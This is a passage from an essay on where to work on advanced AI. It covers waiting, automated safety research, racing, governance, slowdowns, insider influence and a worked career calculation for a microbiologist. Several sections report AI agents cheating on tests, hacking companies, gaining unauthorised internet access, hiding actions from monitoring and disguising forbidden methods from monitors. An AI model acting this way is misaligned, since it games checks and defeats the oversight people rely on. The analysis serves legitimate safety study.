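Other people would wait because they expect AI to change laws, prices, values and technical possibilities so much that any plan made today will be obsolete. They would rather save money, keep their options open and choose projects once they can see what has changed.

One answer is that waiting nearly always brings more information, so without limits this reason for delay would stop anyone from ever acting. Some knowledge will also still hold after AI arrives. AI won't change whether chickens can suffer, and an understanding of human psychology may be especially useful during an upheaval. Stopping work also loses expertise, because if a field shuts down for ten years, its experts will find other jobs and few will be available when it reopens. Like the bottleneck argument, the argument for waiting also counts against many plans for AI itself.

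The main attraction of waiting is being able to choose a project after seeing how AI has affected its value. Suppose AI is as likely to double a project's value as to destroy it. A project worth 10 points today is then still worth 10 on average, so the uncertainties cancel out for someone who commits to it now. Someone who waits can carry out the project if it turns out to be worth 20 points, and switch to another one worth 10 if it doesn't. She averages 15 points, so waiting looks better.

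But she can choose afterwards only if she still has useful resources. By then she might be dead, her savings might be worthless, or AI might be solving the problem so well that her money adds nothing. If there is a one-in-three chance of any of these happening, her average falls back to 10 points and she gains nothing by waiting. Both pessimists and optimists about AI therefore have a reason not to save everything for later. The case for waiting is strongest for someone who expects AI to change her field greatly but leave plenty of problems that money can solve.

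### Leaving the research to AI

A newer argument is that AI systems will soon do so much safety research that present human research will hardly matter. Forethought points out that once AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many AI workers as it can pay for, all equally skilled, without searching for them.

Suppose people will do 1,000 researcher-years of safety work before AI can take over the research, and AI will then do another 100,000 while there is still time to use the results. With logarithmic returns, an extra researcher-year of human work done now is worth only about 1% of what it would be worth without AI's help, because it increases the total by 1/101,000 instead of 1/1,000.

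But AI's help may not come in time, or people may not be able to trust it. If there is a 30% chance that one of these happens, the extra year keeps about 31% of its value, nearly all of it from the cases in which AI doesn't help. Forethought thinks that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there will be little time to use AI workers before superintelligence arrives. It expects more time if automation comes later, because progress would then probably be slower. The argument for leaving research to AI is therefore weakest if automation comes early, which is also when preparing is most urgent.

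A separate problem is that people who don't know whether an AI system has the right goals can't simply accept its assurance that its successor does. Somebody has to develop ways of checking AI systems' research before there is too much of it for people to read. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, human authors rejected some of the results, which suggests that judging research may remain difficult even after doing it has become easy.

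People should also begin early on work that extra workers can't speed up. A study that needs ten month-long experiments in sequence will take ten months, however many AI systems work on it. Passing a law, training inspectors and building enough trust between governments for a treaty also take time. These are examples of what Ord calls serial depth, which would matter more if AI systems did research, because the slow steps would then account for more of the remaining delay.

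Finally, people can prepare to use AI workers well by deciding which questions to give them, obtaining money and computing power, and persuading companies to reserve some of their best systems for safety. In the example, preparation that increased AI's safety research by a fifth would achieve about 18 times as much as doubling all the human research done beforehand. This suggests that a researcher whose experiments AI could soon run should consider moving to checking, directing or funding AI research, or to a task that will take years even with AI's help. It doesn't justify stopping human research, because the comparison applies only if AI's help arrives and is reliable.

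## Choosing what to do about advanced AI

People who agree that AI will dominate the future and that now is the time to act can still give opposite advice. Some want to be the first to build advanced AI. Others want to make it safe, govern it, slow it down, or improve the values and institutions that will surround it. Some of these plans combine well, but if a donor funds both faster work at a laboratory and a campaign to halt that work, each grant partly undoes the other.

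### Five conclusions from one premise

The argument for building first is that a careful company or a democratic country that gets there before its rivals can choose the systems' goals and decide who may use them. AI could then help make those choices last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stresses the danger of coming second. In the summer of 2026 he warned about authoritarian governments building "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US", as quoted by the programmer Willison.

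Some safety-minded companies hope for a "race to the top", in which they lead and rivals copy their standards. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this also speeds up the race to superintelligence. Suppose a careful developer's AI would go wrong 10% of the time and a careless developer's 30%. If a new careful competitor raises the chance of a careful winner from 30% to 40%, the overall risk falls from 24% to 22%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and this adds more than two percentage points to both failure rates, the newcomer has raised the overall risk. Defenders answer that a company in front has more room to slow down near the end than a company in third place. That is true, but it helps only if the leader does slow down.

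Technical safety researchers look for ways to give AI the goals its developers intend. A method that works could have lasting effects, because each generation of systems would help train the next. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, argues for more of this work: "We have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." But *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, warns that progress on alignment may increase the risk of misuse. A system that reliably obeys its owner will also obey an owner who wants to seize power. One reply, from MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), is that advanced AI should be corrigible (accept correction) but also have good values of its own. This would help against dictators, but somebody would have to decide which values are good, and a system with firm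 values may accept correction less readily.

Those who prefer governance point out that a law binds companies that would never volunteer, and can outlast any chief executive. After AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, the US congressman Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI". Critics fear that the leading companies will write the rules to keep out competitors. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. It also reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public, and business loses power as an issue becomes politically important. The reply is reasonable,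 but whether rules keep out competitors also depends on their details. Amodei wants new rules to cover only the most powerful models, and would let a regulator decide which those are.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, "I do recommend slowing the intelligence explosion." His reason is that human institutions don't speed up when technology does. If the century of technological progress after 1925 had happened in ten years, the Manhattan Project would have started about three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. A slower transition would give people time to make decisions that last. According to the Center for AI Safety, over 50,000 people have gone further and signed an open letter of October 2025 that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.

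A company that slows down alone may lose its place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. The usual reply is to develop ways of checking that rivals have slowed down too. Companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because a joint slowdown might count as an illegal cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful.

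The last group would work on AI's surroundings. MacAskill divides the problem into surviving this century and "making good futures even better". He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but that a future in which it survives would have only 10% of the value of the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would then add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on the two starting figures. If both were 50%, the two problems would be equally large.

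MacAskill considers tractability the best argument against his view, and claims only that improving the futures in which we survive is roughly as high a priority as making survival more likely. On his numbers, an hour spent improving those futures does more good than an hour spent on survival if it solves more than a thirty-sixth as large a share of its problem. Nobody knows whether it does. He suggests trying to find out, and lists some places to start, including reducing the risk that a few people seize power and deciding what rights digital beings should have.

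Vinding reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that AI will dominate. He argues that this premise doesn't support technical safety or AI governance in particular, though people tacitly assume that any work on AI outcomes must be one or the other. Values, diplomatic relations, collective wisdom and institutions that have nothing to do with AI today will also affect how people develop and use AI. He thinks these factors may offer as much concentrated influence as the design of a single system, because one law or widely held norm affects many developers and AI systems at once. He considers working on them, or building up people and money for later, among the most promising strategies at this point, though he doesn't dismiss the others.

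His logical point is correct, but in practice work on general values is slow and hard to evaluate, and someone who expects advanced AI within five years may not have time for it. She can still work on the context by picking a narrower target, such as the rules for when an army may let AI make decisions.

### Garfinkel's three cases, eight years later

In 2018, Garfinkel examined three ways AI might do lasting damage: instability, lock-in and accidents. He had doubts about each, but events since then have resolved some of those doubts.

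Garfinkel thought AI might cause instability by changing which countries are powerful, by favouring attackers over defenders, or by leading governments to misjudge each other during rapid change. Competition has clearly increased. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials judged it similarly capable. MacAskill gives a historical reason to worry about speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions during the Cuban missile crisis, said that with 24 hours to decide instead of thirteen days, the Americans would probably have acted much more aggressively. But none of this shows how likely AI is to cause a war, or whether the war would affect the very long run, which were Garfinkel's two reservations.

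Garfinkel thought it unlikely that anyone would soon lock in truly irreversible decisions about AI. MacAskill and other writers have since described several ways this could happen. Experience so far fits Garfinkel's view better, at least for the design of the models. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, an AI agent took about 60 hours to change how an early version of a leading model behaved on ten kinds of failure. If retraining is that easy, the values in today's models are unlikely to be permanent. Laws and government agencies set up now may well outlast any model, which is some reason to work on governance.

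The evidence about accidents has changed most. In 2018, Garfinkel found the published case for worrying about them thin. It relied largely on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and on essays by Yudkowsky, and its standard example was a factory owner who tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. Garfinkel noted that machines already learned behaviour too subtle for anyone to specify precisely, such as recognising faces, so it wasn't clear why they couldn't learn human preferences too. In a later interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that if fundamental safety problems existed, people would probably see mild versions before extreme ones.

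Mild versions occurred in 2026. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The legislators call these events a warning shot. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

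These incidents weaken one of Garfinkel's objections, because they happened without any single system leaping far ahead of the rest. They also suggest that failure to understand isn't the main problem, since an agent that cheats on a test may know what its developers wanted. But Garfinkel was right that warnings would come first, and people did respond to them. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this. None of the incidents did the kind of lasting damage that matters to a longtermist. Someone who thinks a much more capable system would do such damage is still extrapolating, but now from real failures rather than thought experiments about paperclips.

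### Whether insiders can steer

Many people who worry about AI join the companies that build it, hoping to influence them. The record of 2026 is mixed.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic employs many people who care about safety, but their presence alone was not enough to preserve a written promise once keeping it could mean falling behind competitors.

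In July, employees of several leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of progress, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. On 28 July, the list of signatories had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, according to a copy made by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Within about a week of the letter's publication, more than 1,300 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

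The letter asks for less than some of the coverage implied. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses it, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks people to prepare for future coordination rather than to change the pace now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories think no company or country can slow development alone. The letter is good evidence of what many insiders fear, but it is much less clear that it changed what their employers did.

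Two pauses followed. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It tightened security, had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities.

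UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that, according to Amodei, no safety incident caused it. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and over 100 more employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the lost time. Amodei also proposed federal laws that would require outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed a movable limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but did not say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

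These pauses show that a company's leaders can stop work for weeks. OpenAI's pause followed an incident that might have forced any management to act, so it is weak evidence of the influence of safety-minded staff. Anthropic's is better evidence, because the company chose it without an emergency. But it may not have been a great sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, and one editor argued that slower progress benefits the companies financially, since each new model costs more than the last. The delay is also consistent with the February policy if Anthropic thinks it has a significant lead.

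Less senior employees have less protection. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had raised concerns about designs that might make AI systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, someone who joins a company to influence it should allow for the chance of losing her position when she disagrees with it most.

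### When safety work speeds AI up

A job at a leading laboratory can also make the technology arrive sooner. A more dependable model is easier to sell, and the revenue pays for the next one. If a company would otherwise have moved one of its engineers to the safety team, hiring a safety researcher leaves that engineer free to build a more capable model.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether safety work also speeds up AI development. Suppose 5,000 people work on advancing frontier AI and contribute equally. One more person brings advanced AI forward by a five-thousandth of a year, or about 1.75 hours, for each year of work. Suppose also that each month of delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, because others would use the time to prepare. Losing 1.75 hours then adds about 2.4 in a million to the risk. A safety researcher who directly lowers the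 risk by 2 in a million a year does net harm if her work speeds up her company as much as an average colleague's does. If it speeds up the company a tenth as much, she keeps 88% of the benefit.

These numbers are invented, and the value of delay is especially uncertain. The delay could increase the risk if it let a careless rival take the lead, and speeding up a careful company would then be an advantage. Someone considering such a job should therefore estimate separately how much the work will speed up the company and whether that would be bad.

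Differential technological development is an attempt to avoid this problem, based on the assumption that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than their dates. Suppose a dangerous capability will probably arrive in 2034 and the protection against it in 2036, which leaves 24 months of exposure. Research that brings the protection forward by a year and the danger forward by three months reduces the exposure to 15 months. If the research brought both forward by a year, the exposure would stay the same, even if the research was called safety work.

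The strategy is sensible where the two can be separated. Better detection of new pathogens, for example, does little to help anyone build AI. The strategy works badly when one discovery serves both purposes. For example, Anthropic has published the code for its automated safety researchers, and a loop that tries many training methods and keeps the best could presumably be used for goals other than safety.

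It also struggles because making AI more capable is easier than making it safer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who want a more capable model can train one, measure its score and try again. Safety researchers can't let a dangerous system loose to see whether it misbehaves, so they rely on indirect evidence that they have to interpret. AI that does research may therefore speed up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can help safety researchers as much as they already help to develop their own successors.

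A final weakness is that protective work can mislead people. If a safety assessment is convincing but wrong, a company may release a system it would otherwise have held back, and the research will have hastened the danger.

### What automated safety research leaves for people

An August 2026 study offers some evidence about which human work will remain useful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten known failures in other models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

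Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The experimenters then used three to five public tests to measure how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. The agents never saw the test questions, and the experimenters disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also held back one test for each failure to check whether the improvement extended beyond the public tests.

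The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on the tests they had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help.

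The comparison is biased towards the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, which tends to select lucky scores. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, but says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The agents still cost much less than researchers, leaving aside the computing for training. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960. One researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

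Another experiment tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version had closed 72% after Anthropic's full training. The experiment covered only the same ten failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

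All of this applies to failures that somebody has already described and learned to measure. People devising another method to reduce sycophancy now compete with agents that cost very little, but the agents could do nothing until people had chosen the failures and assembled the tests. Chen and colleagues say that new or rare failures have no tests, and that some may appear only over days of work, which makes experiments slow. People are therefore still needed to notice new failures, design tests that predict real behaviour, and check the agents. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model to try for a better score, but in some they tried to disguise a forbidden method. They were not trying hard to avoid detection, but future agents might.

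Bowkis and colleagues think the hardest part is combining the evidence. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all three miss the problem whenever it is false, the chance that they all miss it is about 5%, or fifty times higher. Automated researchers with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and they may make mistakes that human reviewers have never seen. The ability to judge how much seemingly separate results depend on one another is therefore likely to stay valuable, although people are not especially good at it either.

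### A biologist makes the five decisions

Suppose a 45-year-old microbiologist studies drug-resistant bacteria and wants to improve the long-run outcome. In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel said he would want the arguments to be much better analysed before telling someone doing good work in another field to switch to AI. She can work through those arguments for her own case, using rough numbers.

She first estimates a 60% chance that AI will dominate. If it does, 100 points depend on whether AI goes well, and if it doesn't, she assumes that work on alignment achieves nothing. So on average, 60 points are at stake.

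She thinks early work can change the result, and gives any success an even chance of lasting. She is only 80% sure that alignment research would help, because it might also speed AI up or make misuse easier. She is 90% sure that work to prevent biological attacks would help, for instance by testing whether AI models help people make pathogens and by improving checks on orders for synthetic DNA. About 20 points depend on preventing these attacks if AI dominates, because AI would spread dangerous knowledge, and 10 if it doesn't. The weighted average is 16.

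To compare the options, she estimates how much she could achieve in each. As a newcomer to alignment, she might shift the odds by one in a million a year. The study by Chen and colleagues is a reason not to choose a higher estimate, since agents can already do some of the work she would be learning. She could shift the odds by eight in a million a year by working against biological attacks, where she has experience. In her present job she could shift them by ten in a million, and she is 95% confident about the direction, but only one point of long-run value is at stake.

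Timing comes next. She gives equal chances to advanced AI arriving in 4, 10 or 20 years, and assumes that work done after that achieves nothing. Retraining for alignment would take three years and moving to biosecurity six months, so the expected number of useful years differs. The leverage formula then gives these results:

| Option | Points at stake | Shift per year, in millionths | Useful years | Certainty about direction | Leverage, in millionths of a point |
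|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in her present job | 1 | 10 | 11.3 | 95% | 51 |
| Retrain for alignment | 60 | 1 | 8.3 | 80% | 150 |
| Prevent biological attacks | 16 | 8 | 10.8 | 90% | 555 |

She should work on preventing biological attacks, which is almost four times as good as retraining even though far more depends on AI alignment.

She still has to choose a task, and she prefers detection, screening, and testing AI models in a secure setting, because research that makes a virus more transmissible in order to study it might help attackers more than defenders. If Congress passed the laws Amodei proposes, outside bodies would have to test models for biological dangers, which would create more jobs for people like her. Her laboratory skills should also stay useful for some time. MacAskill expects AI to speed up computational biology quickly, but slow physical experiments and human trials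 will hold back other parts of the field.

Most of her assumptions could be wrong and biosecurity would still score higher than alignment. If AI were certain to dominate, alignment would score 250 and biosecurity 693. If she were also certain that alignment research helps, and knew that advanced AI was 20 years away, the scores would be 850 and 1,248.

The answer depends much more on her eightfold advantage in biosecurity. If she could shift the odds there by only two in a million a year, that option would score 139 and retraining for alignment would be slightly better. This could easily happen if her new employer would otherwise have hired someone 75% as good, because she would then add only a quarter of her work's effect, or two in a million. The same discount might apply to alignment jobs, so she should ask employers in both fields who else they could hire. The stakes matter in the same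 way, because the formula multiplies them by the shift in the odds. If she came to believe that survivors of even the worst pandemic would rebuild, and cut the 16 points to below about 4.3, she should retrain for alignment.
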